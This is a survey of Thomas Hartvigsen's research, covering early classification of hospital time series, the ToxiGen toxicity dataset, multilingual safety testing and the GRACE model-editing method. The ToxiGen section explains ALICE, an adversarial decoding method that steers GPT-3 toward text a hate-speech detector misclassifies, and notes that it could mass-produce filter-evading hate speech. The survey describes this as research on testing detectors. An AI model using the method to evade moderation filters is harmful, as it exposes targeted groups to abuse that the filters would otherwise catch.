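# Thomas Hartvigsen: Career and Research from Worcester Polytechnic Institute to the University of Virginia

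## Doctoral training at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, 2016–2021

Thomas Hartvigsen is an assistant professor of data science at the University of Virginia who works on machine learning for language and health. His best-known projects are ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset for detecting hate speech that contains no slurs, and GRACE, a method for correcting a language model's mistakes while the model stays in use. His earlier doctoral research addressed the narrower problem of how soon a computer can make a prediction about a patient and when it should hold off.

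The curriculum vitae of Hartvigsen (2025) lists a BA in applied mathematics from the State University of New York at Geneseo in 2016, and an earlier version from 2023 adds a summer of research at the University of Arizona in 2015. After Geneseo, Hartvigsen went to Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI), a technical university in Massachusetts, and earned a master's degree in data science in 2018 and a PhD in 2021. A GAANN fellowship, funded by the US Department of Education, paid tuition and a stipend for five years. Hartvigsen was also an intern at UMass Medical School from August 2018 to September 2019. Elke Rundensteiner and Xiangnan Kong advised the PhD, and Randy Paffenroth and Jenna Wiens also sat on the doctoral committee.

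### Some basic concepts

A time series is a sequence of measurements taken over time, such as a patient's heart rate during a hospital stay. A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input. *Time Series Classification*, a guide to the aeon software library, gives the example of predicting from a heart trace whether a patient is sick.

Hartvigsen's classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the network examples with known labels, measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. If training goes well, the network will also correctly label examples that were not in the training set. A recurrent network, a type suited to time series, processes one step at a time and updates a list of numbers, called the hidden state, that summarises the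 steps so far.

A language model is a neural network trained on text to predict and generate text. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, specific set of examples. Hartvigsen's doctoral work on timing needed neither, but the research from 2021 on is hard to understand without them.

### Hospital infections and the question of when

Hartvigsen's first publications were about infections that patients catch in hospital. CREST (2017), whose first author was his colleague Cansu Sen, combined several kinds of data to estimate the risk of infection with *Clostridium difficile*, a bacterium that inflames the gut. Two papers in 2018 were about MRSA, a staphylococcus that resists common antibiotics. One, on predicting MRSA early from electronic health records, was runner-up for best student paper at the International Conference on Health Informatics. In 2020 the group published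 an evaluation of the clinical performance of a system for predicting *C. difficile* infection.

Predictions of infection tend to become more accurate as a patient's hospital record grows, but by the end of the stay the infection has already done its damage. In the first hours, clinicians still have time to act, but the record contains little data, and a ward that gets too many false alarms will start ignoring them. Hartvigsen (2018) starts from this trade-off in his master's thesis, *Adaptively-Halting RNN for Tunable Early Time Series Classification*, and argues that some accuracy is often worth giving up if clinicians gain time to treat an infection and keep it from spreading.

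The problem is called early classification, which means assigning a label to a time series before seeing all of it. The simplest approach is to choose a fixed time in advance, say hour six, and always predict then. That is too late for patients whose signs appear at hour two and too early for those whose signs appear at hour nine. Other researchers had searched training data for shapelets, short stretches of a series that indicate its label, and then watched for them in new series. But the number of candidate shapelets grows exponentially with the number of variables, and a hospital record has many variables. Neither approach gave users a direct way to set how much accuracy they would give up for an earlier answer.

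### The adaptive-halting network

Hartvigsen's answer first appeared in the thesis and then, in revised form, at KDD 2019, a data-mining conference. In *Adaptive-Halting Policy Network for Early Classification*, Hartvigsen, Sen and colleagues (2019) call the system EARLIEST.

At each step t, a recurrent network takes in the new measurements and updates its hidden state Sₜ. A small second network, the controller, turns that state into a probability of halting:

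pₜ = σ(W·Sₜ + b)

Here W and b are weights, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The controller also takes the step number as an input. The program then halts at random with probability pₜ. Otherwise, it waits for the next step and repeats the process. Once it halts, a third network, the discriminator, converts Sₜ into a probability for each label, and the most probable label is the prediction. If the program never halts, the discriminator labels the series at the last step.

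Training the controller is the hard part because a record shows whether the patient died, but not the hour at which the death became predictable. So the paper uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, with a reward of +1 when the discriminator's label is right and −1 when it is wrong. Training makes choices more probable if they led to a better result than usual, and less probable if they led to a worse one. Early in training, the program also replaces many of the controller's choices with random ones so that the network tries alternatives before settling on one pattern of choices.

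With only this reward, the controller would tend to wait, since more data usually help. The paper therefore adds a penalty for waiting. The full quantity that training minimises is

J = J(labels) + α·J(halting) − λ·Σ log pₜ

The term J(labels) measures the discriminator's errors, and J(halting) falls as the controller's expected reward rises. The sum runs over every step up to the halt. When the probability of halting at a step is low, −log pₜ is large, so that step adds more to the total. λ scales these additions and is the only setting a user adjusts to balance earliness against accuracy.

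In an invented example, the task is to predict whether a patient will test positive for MRSA. The data follow the format of the master's thesis, which averages vital signs by the hour over the first ten hours. In hour 1 the heart rate is 82 and the temperature is 36.9 °C. The controller outputs 0.05, and the draw is "wait". The readings are similar in hour 2, and the output is 0.10. In hour 3 the heart rate is 96 and the temperature is 37.8 °C. The output rises to 0.30, but the draw is again "wait". In hour 4 the heart rate is 112 and the temperature is 38.6 °C, the output rises to 0.80, and the program halts. The discriminator estimates the probability of infection at 0.85, and the alarm goes out six hours before the record ends.

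The four penalties, using natural logarithms, are 3.00, 2.30, 1.20 and 0.22, or 6.72 in total. With λ at 0.014 this adds only 0.09 to J. With λ at 0.1 it adds 0.67, which is large compared with a reward of 1. A controller that halted in hour 1 with probability 0.80 would have added only about 0.02, even with λ at 0.1. So a large λ pushes training towards quick answers, including some wrong ones, while a small λ barely penalizes waiting. λ has no clinical unit, so a hospital cannot look up the value that gives "at most one false alarm a day". Somebody has to train the model at many settings and compare the results.

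### What the tests found

The group began with artificial data, where the right moment to stop is known. Each series is a row of zeros, with a single 1 in the positive cases. A good system should stop at the 1. EARLIEST mostly did, whether the 1s were spread evenly, clustered in the middle or skewed to one end, although it was trained without information about their positions.

Hartvigsen and his coauthors tested EARLIEST on real data from three public sources and compared it with three other recurrent networks. Two of these stop at a preset step, and the third stops once its confidence in a label passes a threshold.

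| Task | Data | Average gain in accuracy over the best rival | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 11,508 patients, five vital signs, ten daily averages | 0.96% | 1.91% |
| Epileptic seizure | 4,600 brain recordings, 17 steps each | 2.61% | 9.77% |
| Surge of tweets on a topic | 2,542 series, ten steps each | 2.81% | 12.88% |

EARLIEST matched or beat competing methods at every average stopping time, but its gain on the hospital data was small. The hospital test was also easier than prediction on a real ward. The group selected equal numbers of patients who survived and died, and it used daily averages, so earliness was measured in days rather than hours. The researchers also left shapelet methods out of the comparison, saying they did not support a range of trade-offs between accuracy and earliness.

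The thesis also reports a weaker result that is not in the KDD paper. On 2,600 records for MRSA, one of the infections that this line of work began with, EARLIEST did no better than networks that stop at a fixed hour. Hartvigsen concludes that some series cannot be classified early. That seems right, because if nothing in the first hours distinguishes the patients who will test positive, no stopping rule can identify them that soon. It also means that the method's value depends heavily on the disease.

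### Stop&Hop and irregular measurements

EARLIEST processes data at regular time steps, but hospital measurements are taken at irregular intervals. A monitor may log a pulse every few minutes while the laboratory returns a blood count once a day. The earlier papers handled this by averaging measurements over hours or days and filling the gaps with each variable's mean. This discards the timing of the measurements, which is itself informative. For example, doctors order more blood sugar tests for patients at risk of diabetes, so the number of tests is a clue to that risk before any result comes back.

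In *Stop&Hop*, Hartvigsen, Gerych and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the system for such data. Their recurrent network can compute a hidden state at any moment. When a variable has no new value, the network blends the last value with the patient's own average so far, giving the last value less weight as time passes. If the last heart rate was 110, the average is 90 and the weight has fallen to one half, the network uses 100.

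The other change is that the program chooses how long to wait between checks. A stopping policy takes the hidden state, the current provisional label and the time, and outputs the probability of stopping. If the program does not stop, a hopping policy outputs an average wait, and the program draws the actual wait, or hop, from a bell curve centered on that average. For the invented patient, a check at 2.0 hours might lead to a hop of 1.4 hours and another check at 3.4 hours, whether or not a nurse took a reading then. The rewards are the same as in EARLIEST, and λ again sets how heavily delay is penalized.

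On artificial data in which half the signals came early and half late, Stop&Hop's stopping times followed the true ones almost exactly. The main medical test used records of 4,000 intensive-care patients from PhysioNet, a public archive, with 42 variables over the first 48 hours. The measure was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor. Stop&Hop scored higher than EARLIEST and a confidence-threshold method at every average stopping time until all three converged at about 0.82 using the whole record. Because 13.8% of the patients had died, this test was more realistic than the balanced one of 2019.

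The paper also reports gains in detecting walking and running from phone sensors, mostly early in each 100-minute window, but each of those datasets comes from a single person. In the experiments, the group updated the hidden state only when a real reading arrived, so they did not fully test the model's ability to reassess a patient between readings.

Hartvigsen and colleagues concede that an early false alarm about cancer can cause distress and expense. They argue that delay also does harm, and that designing a classifier to ignore timing implicitly favours one side of this trade-off. This is a fair defence of making the trade-off adjustable, though it leaves open who in a hospital should adjust it.

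### The dissertation

Hartvigsen's dissertation, *Prediction and Observation Timing in Time Series Classification* (2021), groups these projects by the two kinds of timing in its title. Prediction timing covers EARLIEST and an extension for cases where several labels may apply at once. Hartvigsen, Sen and colleagues give types of infection as an example in *Recurrent Halting Chain for Early Multi-label Classification* (2020), since a patient can have more than one and the labels may depend on each other. Observation timing covers a model that searches long, irregular series for the short stretches that matter. Stop&Hop combines the two kinds of timing, and the dissertation presents it as the first work to do so.

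Early classification remains an active and contested field. In *Early Classification of Time Series*, Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024) sort its methods into a taxonomy and run an extensive benchmark. The penalty for delay is still central to the problem. Some critics have called for the whole field to start again with greater rigour.

DAISY, Rundensteiner's research group at WPI, reported Hartvigsen's successful defence on 1 December 2021 and said he would start a postdoctoral position at MIT in the spring. He had spent the summer of 2021 as an intern at Microsoft, where he worked with sentences instead of vital signs.

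## The Microsoft internship and the ToxiGen dataset, 2021–2022, and what followed

Hartvigsen's internship at Microsoft ran from May to August 2021 and led to a dataset for training programs that detect hate speech. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) described it in *ToxiGen*, a paper for ACL, a leading conference on language processing. Of his co-authors, Hamid Palangi was then at Microsoft Research and had moved to Google by July 2025. Maarten Sap was at the Allen Institute for AI and Carnegie Mellon University, and was still at Carnegie Mellon in 2025. Saadia Gabriel was at the University of Washington and later went to the University of California, Los Angeles. Dipankar Ray and Ece Kamar worked at Microsoft. Hartvigsen's curriculum vitae also lists a patent that all six co-authors share.

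### Why detectors failed

Social networks use toxicity detectors to find abusive posts, and developers use them to filter what language models write. Many detectors treated mentions of minority groups as a sign of toxicity, because much of their training data came from the web, where people often mention these groups in order to attack them. In Social Bias Frames, a collection of social media posts from 2020, more than 93% of the mentions of Jewish people are toxic. A detector can score well on such data by flagging every mention. In a later talk, Hartvigsen described what a model learns from seeing a group's name: "that is the signal of hate" (UVA School of Data Science, *FAIR Symposium Tackles Online Toxicity, AI in Recruiting*, 2025).

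Such detectors flag harmless posts by or about the people they are meant to protect. They also miss implicit toxicity, meaning harmful statements about a group that contain no slurs or swear words. These statements are hard to collect because there are no keywords to search for.

### How the dataset was made

The researchers used GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, to write the missing sentences. GPT-3 readily produced biased text when its input was biased, and they used this tendency to generate toxic examples. For each of 13 groups, they collected some harmless sentences from blogs and news articles and some implicitly toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit. They had GPT-3 write more of each kind, then read the results and added the best to the collection.

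To generate a new statement, a program listed five random sentences from one collection, with a hyphen before each and a final hyphen with no text after it. GPT-3 continued the list with a sixth sentence in the same style. The new statement received the same label as its prompt, so anything generated from toxic examples counted as toxic.

For 14,174 of the statements, the group added a procedure called ALICE, which steers GPT-3 towards sentences that an existing detector gets wrong. GPT-3 writes one word or part of a word at a time, and ALICE scores each candidate:

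score = λ₁·log p(model) + λ₂·log p(detector)

Here p(model) is the probability GPT-3 assigns to the candidate, and p(detector) is the probability that HateBERT, a hate speech detector, assigns to the wrong label for the sentence so far. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.5. The program keeps the ten best partial sentences at each step.

When the prompt is toxic, ALICE favours words that make HateBERT rate the sentence as benign, and when the prompt is harmless, it favours words that make HateBERT rate the sentence as toxic. In an invented example with a toxic prompt, GPT-3 gives word A a probability of 0.4, but HateBERT's probability of "benign" with that word is only 0.1. For word B, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6. Using natural logarithms, A scores −1.61 and B scores −1.06, so B ranks higher, although A would rank higher under GPT-3 alone.

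ToxiGen contains 274,186 statements about Black, Asian, Native American, Latino, Jewish, Muslim, Chinese, Mexican, Middle Eastern and LGBTQ+ people, women, and people with mental or physical disabilities. Half are labelled toxic, and each group has at least 10,000 toxic and 10,000 non-toxic statements. When checked against a list of profanities, 98.2% of the statements contained none. The largest earlier dataset in the paper's comparison had 80,000 posts, of which only 26.1% were implicit.

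### What annotators and detectors made of it

Three paid annotators rated each of 792 statements. For 90.5% of the statements, at least two of the three thought a human had written them. The annotators rated 30.2% as harmful and 4% as ambiguous.

In a larger sample of 8,960 statements, annotators agreed with at least 90% of the automatic "benign" labels. But among statements GPT-3 wrote from toxic prompts, they judged only 58% of those written without ALICE to be toxic, and 67% of those written with it. Since about 95% of the dataset was written without ALICE, annotators would probably judge roughly four in ten of its "toxic" statements not to be toxic.

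The data were still useful. The group fine-tuned two detectors on ToxiGen and tested them on three collections of human-written posts and on ToxiGen's own test set. The measure is again AUC, here for how well a detector ranks toxic statements above harmless ones, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing.

| Test set | HateBERT before | HateBERT after | ToxDectRoBERTa before | ToxDectRoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
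| Social Bias Frames | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ToxiGen | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

The paper reports gains of 7 to 19 points on human writing, but that range applies only to HateBERT. The other detector gained 5 to 9 points. The gains were much larger on ToxiGen's own test, which is unsurprising because GPT-3 wrote both the training and the test sentences.

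Anyone could use the released method to mass-produce hate speech that gets past filters. Hartvigsen and his coauthors acknowledge this risk and argue that ignoring it would not remove it.

### From training detectors to testing language models

ToxiGen soon became a standard safety test for language models. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open models, reports how often they wrote toxic text when prompted with ToxiGen. Before fine-tuning, the rates tended to be highest for prompts about Mexicans, Latinos and women, but they were effectively zero after fine-tuning for chat. Google's *Gemma 2* (2024) gives average toxicity scores of 38 to 48 for its three chat models, compared with 30 and 39 for two older ones.

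Some developers test detection instead. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) breaks down accuracy on ToxiGen by group and finds narrower gaps than in the earlier Phi-4. *Eureka* (2024), a broad comparison of large models, uses ToxiGen for both purposes. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025), which describes an Indian model, uses ToxiGen for the prompts and a ToxiGen-based classifier to grade the output, so any blind spot in the dataset could affect both the prompts and the grading.

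ToxiGen scores are hard to interpret or compare across laboratories unless developers state which prompts, grader and cut-off they used. Meta reported almost no toxic responses from Llama 2's chat models. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) later used ToxiGen prompts as a stress test and counted 34% to 40% of responses as toxic across four instruction-tuned models, three of them from Meta's later Llama 3 family.

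### Criticism of the labels and the machine-written text

Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) merged ToxiGen with four other datasets for *Something Just Like TRuST*. They call ToxiGen's labels "particularly noisy" and blame the assumption that a toxic prompt yields a toxic sentence. The 2022 annotations support this criticism, since annotators rejected about 40% of the toxic labels. The ToxiGen paper had partly anticipated the objection. Its appendix calls the labels "slightly noisy", which seems an understatement, and the group released a second set of labels from a classifier it had fine-tuned on the human ratings.

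*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), which Hartvigsen co-wrote, lists ToxiGen among the approaches to testing that use machine-generated text and warns that such methods often produce unnatural and unrepresentative prompts. ToxiGen's annotators mistook most of its sentences for human writing, but a believable sentence can still be unlike what people usually write online.

### Seventeen languages

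ToxiGen is also entirely in English. PolygloToxicityPrompts has 25,000 prompts in each of 17 languages, or 425,000 in total. To collect them, the researchers searched more than 100 million web documents and used the first half of each one they chose as a prompt. Toxic text was so scarce in nine of the languages that they translated about 70,000 prompts to fill the gap.

The group tested 62 models, with ten continuations per prompt. Perspective API, a widely used detector, scored each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1. Average toxicity ranged from 0.078 for a Llama 2 chat model to 0.328 for Pythia, a model without safety training. Toxicity tended to be higher in languages with less training data. For example, one version of the multilingual model BLOOMZ scored 0.182 in well-resourced languages and 0.222 in poorly resourced ones. *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (2024), a paper by the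 developers of a European model, later used the test.

The new test has more natural prompts than ToxiGen, but its scoring is weaker because it relies on Perspective API, one of the five detectors that the ToxiGen paper had shown to misjudge both harmless mentions and implicit hate. ToxiGen was built to correct those errors.

Four of the same researchers, Jain, Kumar, Hartvigsen and Sap, then worked on a better detector, described in *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025). Given a user's request and a model's reply in any of 17 languages, it detects whether each is harmful, which kinds of harm they involve and whether the model refused. On the group's own test of 29,000 samples, the best version had an F1 score of 87.1 for spotting harmful requests, against 68.0 for Meta's Llama Guard 3. F1 is high only if a detector catches most harmful items and raises few false alarms. On outside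 multilingual tests, the lead over the best rival shrank to about four points.

Machine translation produced 1.47 million of PolyGuard's 1.91 million training samples. *PL-Guard* (2025), a study of safety detection in Polish, notes this heavy reliance on translation. The reliance is odd because PolygloToxicityPrompts had criticised translated tests for losing cultural nuance. Kumar and colleagues checked a small sample of 50 items per language and found that the safety labels almost always still applied after translation. But that check cannot reveal insults that exist only in Polish or Thai, since no English original contains them.

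### Whose judgement counts

All of these projects give each sentence one correct label. The ToxiGen annotations had already suggested a problem with this approach. Annotators had labelled a friendly message to a misogynist movement as harmless, probably because they did not recognise the movement's name. People whom the movement targets might have labelled it differently.

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tests that idea. Gabriel was the senior author, and Hartvigsen and Palangi were co-authors. The team took 2,520 ToxiGen sentences about eight groups and discarded the old labels. For many of the sentences, a language model wrote a preceding comment and a reply to imitate a conversation. This gave 6,822 posts. Three members of the targeted group and three outsiders rated each post, producing about 40,000 ratings.

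Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where insiders saw none, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people, Jewish people and Black people. In posts about Asian people, however, outsiders more often missed harm that insiders saw. A majority vote would hide both patterns.

Existing detectors did poorly against the insiders' labels. Perspective API matched them 58.6% of the time, OpenAI's moderation tool 63.6%, and the best general model 69.7%. A small Llama model that the group fine-tuned on insiders' labels reached 75.2%.

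Suvarna and colleagues conclude that insiders' ratings should be the gold standard, but their evidence for training on those ratings alone is thin, and much weaker than their evidence that raters disagree. The same model reached 74.9% when trained on a majority vote of insiders and outsiders, a difference of about two posts on a test of 669. Models were also scored against insiders' labels, which favours a model trained on them. The approach still reduces each group to one verdict, although Suvarna and colleagues warn that a group average hides the range of views within it.

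### Rules that differ from one community to the next

Online communities also differ in what they tolerate. Steven Johnson, of the University of Virginia's McIntire School of Commerce, led the 2025 FAIR Symposium session on toxicity with Hartvigsen and Sap. The session presented work funded by a Darden School of Business fellowship. Johnson argued that moderation also matters commercially because users avoid platforms full of attacks and advertisers do not want their brands next to such content. Youngwoo Kim, a postdoctoral researcher, added that Reddit depends on more than 60,000 active volunteer moderators a day, whose decisions often depart from the written rules.

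Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) recover those unwritten rules in *Decoding the Rule Book*. They trained a separate detector for each of 97 Reddit communities on comments from 2016 and 2017. During training, the detector splits each comment into two parts, scores them separately and adds the scores to predict whether moderators removed the comment. The researchers can therefore score a single phrase to see how strongly it predicts removal in a given community.

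The detectors reached an F1 of 0.80, almost the same as a standard model whose decisions are harder to inspect. ChatGPT scored 0.70 when given only the community's name and 0.68 when also given the official rules. On a fantasy football forum, those scores were 0.32 and 0.48. Moderators there often removed questions about a user's own team, which no general toxicity detector would flag.

Some detectors also used the old shortcut. Of 60 detectors, 16 flagged all 50 harmless comments that mentioned a "mod", or moderator. In 16% of communities, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the data that contained the word. However, the researchers had included equal numbers of removed and kept comments, whereas moderators normally remove about 5%. At that rate, 90% in the sample corresponds to only about a third on the live site. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a detector trained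 on historical data may learn habits that moderators do not want repeated.

### African American English

Early moderation systems also flagged African American English as toxic more often than standard English. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) examine whether people who write in the dialect get worse answers from language models. A language model rewrote 2,850 exam questions and 1,333 logic problems using 11 grammatical features of the dialect. Native speakers rated a sample of the converted sentences 7.97 out of 10 for realism.

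All seven models tested were less accurate on the rewritten questions in every category. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 71.1% in social science and from 82.1% to 74.5% in science and mathematics, but only from 63.8% to 62.0% in logic. The models also gave simpler explanations. Some of the loss may come from the conversion, since translating the questions back gave 93.7% equivalence in meaning, but that would hardly explain the 14-point drop in social science. These models are several generations old, so the gap may differ in current systems.

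### The continuing collaborations

Sap and Hartvigsen have co-written five papers: ToxiGen, PolygloToxicityPrompts, PolyGuard, the dialect study and *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025). *Breaking mBad!* uses pairs of toxic and neutral sentences to make a model less toxic across languages. Gabriel worked on ToxiGen, ModelCitizens and the dialect study. Johnson's work with Hartvigsen has moved beyond moderation. Hartvigsen's ACL Anthology author page lists a 2026 paper with Johnson on whether language models keep track of the time period a conversation is about.

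Palangi and Hartvigsen have co-written four papers: ToxiGen, ModelCitizens, a 2024 paper on making models more robust, and the 2023 paper on GRACE, the editing method Hartvigsen developed at MIT.

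## MIT with Marzyeh Ghassemi, 2022–2023, and the editing of deployed models

In January 2022 Hartvigsen became a postdoctoral associate at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), working with Marzyeh Ghassemi, who studies machine learning in health care. According to Hartvigsen's curriculum vitae, Hartvigsen moved to the University of Virginia in August 2023 and was a visiting assistant professor at MIT until June 2024.

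Ghassemi was already sceptical of some popular tools, and in 2021 had published *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* with two colleagues. Ghassemi's papers with Hartvigsen cover fairness in chest X-ray diagnosis, checklists for classifying disease and what medicine might learn from aviation.

### Explanations that fit some groups better than others

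Many predictive models are too complex for people to follow. A common remedy is to fit a simpler model that imitates the original and use it to explain the original's predictions. Fidelity is how closely the simpler model matches the original, measured, for example, by the share of cases in which the two agree. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), including Hartvigsen and Ghassemi, asked whether fidelity differs between groups of people in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. The paper appeared at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

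Unequal fidelity can make an unfair model look fair. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, a gap of 20 points, while the imitation approves 55% of men and 50% of women, a gap of 5. The paper proves that the change in the gap always equals the difference between the two groups' average errors. Here the imitation is 5 points too low for men and 10 too high for women, so the gap shrinks by 15. An auditor who examined only the imitation would miss most of the gap.

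The researchers used four public datasets covering income, law students' bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. For each dataset, they trained a neural network and a simpler statistical model, then applied four explanation methods. Two, LIME and SHAP, explain one prediction at a time. The other two, an additive model and a small decision tree, approximate the trained model's predictions across all cases.

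The largest gap appeared when LIME approximated the neural network on the bar exam data, where fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below the average. On the income data, fidelity for men and women differed by 20.6 points. On the intensive-care data, the only medical set, the same test gave a difference of just 1.4 points between the sexes, although a decision tree produced an 8.1-point difference in AUC. SHAP had no gaps when it used every variable, but it did when it used fewer, which people often prefer because short explanations are easier to read.

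Retraining LIME with extra weight on the cases it had got wrong narrowed the gaps on three of the four datasets when the original model was a neural network. Balancing the groups in the decision tree's training data helped much less.

The team also simulated an admissions officer who relies on such explanations. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger gaps in accuracy between decisions about men and women, and the team estimated more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 law school applicants. That number is only illustrative, because the assumptions about how people respond to explanations came from studies of a different task.

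Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that observational data cannot establish whether explanations are fair without causal assumptions. If they are right, a fidelity gap can reveal a problem, but the absence of a gap does not prove that an explanation is fair.

### Correcting a model already in use

Hartvigsen's main project at MIT was about correcting mistakes that users find in deployed models. Model editing changes a trained model's outputs for chosen inputs without retraining it or disturbing its other behaviour. Lifelong model editing means making many such corrections one after another while the model is in use. Most earlier methods made a single edit or several at once, and research had found that performance could drop sharply after only ten edits in a row.

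The motive was partly political, as Hartvigsen described a "power imbalance" between the few who have the money to train and update large models and everyone else in the UVA School of Data Science's 2023 interview, *Q&A*. Small, cheap updates would spread control over models' knowledge. *Aging with GRACE* (2022), which Hartvigsen wrote with Sankaranarayanan, Palangi, Yoon Kim and Ghassemi, gives the example of Meta's LLaMA, which took 2,048 processors 21 days to train, at a cost of more than $2.4 million. The paper appeared in 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

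### How GRACE works

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, called an activation, from the layer below and passes a new one up. Texts with similar meanings tend to produce similar activations, so the distance between two activations roughly measures how much the texts differ.

GRACE attaches a lookup table to one layer and leaves all the model's weights unchanged. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the activation that entered the layer for an input the model got wrong. The value replaces the layer's output whenever a new input's activation falls within the radius of the key.

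For an input with activation h, GRACE finds the nearest key k and computes

output = v if distance(h, k) < ε, otherwise f(h)

Here v and ε are that key's value and radius, and f is the layer's ordinary calculation. An input outside the nearest key's radius gets the same answer as before any editing. To find v, GRACE starts from random numbers and adjusts them for up to 100 training steps so that the model produces the corrected answer.

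When a user reports a new mistake, GRACE measures the distance from the mistake's activation to the nearest key. It compares this distance with the key's radius plus a starting radius the user has set.

- If the distance is larger, or the table is empty, GRACE adds a new key with the starting radius.
- If the distance is not larger and the nearest key has the same correct answer, GRACE expands that key's radius by the starting radius and adds no new key.
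- If the distance is not larger but the correct answers differ, GRACE adds a new key and splits the space, giving both keys a radius of half the distance between them.

In an invented example, a model sorts court rulings by topic, the activations lie on a line, and the starting radius is 1.

| Correct topic | Position | Distance to nearest key | Action | Table afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0 | no keys yet | add | key at 0, radius 1 |
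| Privacy | 1.5 | 1.5 | expand | key at 0, radius 2 |
| Unions | −1.2 | 1.2 | split | key at 0, radius 0.6; key at −1.2, radius 0.6 |

After the split, the model assigns the right topics to the rulings at 0 and −1.2. The ruling at 1.5 now lies outside the first key's radius, so the model repeats its original mistake, and the table contains no record of the lost correction. If a user reports the mistake again, GRACE expands the first key's radius to 1.6, because the distance of 1.5 is less than 0.6 + 1. The model then assigns the right topics to all three rulings, because the ruling at −1.2 is still nearest to its own key.

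### What the tests found

The group tested GRACE on three tasks. A small model called T5 answered factual questions, and another called BERT sorted US Supreme Court rulings by topic. In the third task, GPT-2 was used to replace false sentences in machine-written biographies with the correct ones from Wikipedia. The group measured performance on that task by perplexity, which is lower when the model gives a text a higher probability.

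| Task and measure | Edits | Editing data, before and after | Original test data, before and after | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions (F1) | 1,000 | 0.31, 0.96 | 0.72, 0.69 | 137 |
| Rulings (accuracy) | 381 | 0.55, 0.82 | 0.99, 0.81 | 252 |
| Biographies (perplexity) | 1,392 | 132.7, 7.1 | 16.0, 15.8 | 1,341 |

The paper compares GRACE with seven alternatives, and GRACE best balanced keeping corrections with preserving earlier abilities. On the questions, ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.82 on the editing data but 0.56 on the original test. On the rulings, fine-tuning with periodic retraining on all past edits matched GRACE's 0.83 on the editing data but scored 0.67 on the original test. ROME, an editor that rewrites selected weights, had a perplexity of 103.8 on the corrected biographies.

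The comparison put some rivals at a greater disadvantage than others. MEND is normally trained in advance on example edits, which the researchers withheld because they assumed users would not have any. They also relabelled three topics in the rulings' training data to exaggerate a real change in how the categories are used. Even GRACE lost 18 points of accuracy on the older rulings, a large drop for a method meant to leave a model's other behaviour unchanged.

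The number of keys indicates how far corrections carry over to other inputs. The 1,000 question edits were 200 questions in five phrasings each, so one key could often cover several. In the biographies, nearly every edit needed its own key, so GRACE was mostly memorising. In a longer test with 3,000 edits, corrections carried over best to new phrasings when made in the middle layers and with a larger radius, but a larger radius also disturbed more unrelated answers.

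Editing slowed the question-answering model by a factor of 1.32 on average, and the slowdown did not increase as the table grew to about 4,500 keys. Users can also inspect the table and delete an entry, which is much harder with edits spread through a model's weights.

Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledge that GRACE does not handle the implications of an edit. If an edit changes the model's answer about the latest US pandemic from swine flu to COVID, its answer about the second-to-last pandemic stays the same.

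The argument about control also has a weakness, because GRACE can spread control only over models whose developers release the weights. It has to read and replace activations inside the model, so someone who can reach a model only through a company's website cannot use it. The researchers themselves edited GPT-2 instead of GPT-3, which had written the false biographies, because GPT-3 was proprietary and too large.

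### Half a million facts

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), with Hartvigsen as last author, ran a larger test of editing in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*. They compared successive copies of Wikidata, a public database of facts, from February to July 2024 and turned the changes into 506,035 question-and-answer pairs, called WikiBigEdit. Further questions tested whether each update left similar facts unchanged, could be combined with other updates, and still held when the question was reworded, sometimes in the style of a pirate or a detective.

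The team applied the updates to five language models in eight batches. ROME and MEMIT, which write facts into selected weight matrices, ruined a model within a few hundred updates. WISE, which keeps its edits in separate copies of the weights, lasted longer, but its accuracy fell to the unedited model's level within the first 10,000 updates.

Two general-purpose techniques did better. One was continued fine-tuning of a small set of added weights. This eventually caused the model to lose earlier facts, but blending the old and new weights after each batch largely prevented the loss. The other was retrieval augmentation, which gives a model relevant documents or facts when it answers. Here a program stored every updated question with its answer, found the two stored questions most similar to a new one and put them in the prompt.

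Retrieval was almost perfect on the stored questions because the prompt contained the answer. It scored 78.6% on reworded questions and 66.2% on the pirate and detective versions. Answering took at most twice as long.

But retrieval helped little with questions that combine two facts, such as who makes the device that podcasts are named after. That question never mentions the iPod, so a search for similar questions easily misses the fact that Apple makes it. The program found both facts for only 10% of such questions, and even then the models struggled to combine them. GRACE had much the same problem in the pandemic example.

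Newer models may handle such questions better, because a model that writes out the intermediate fact has a chance to use a correction to it. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) found that a model reasoned step by step on 75% of these questions before editing and 81.3% afterwards.

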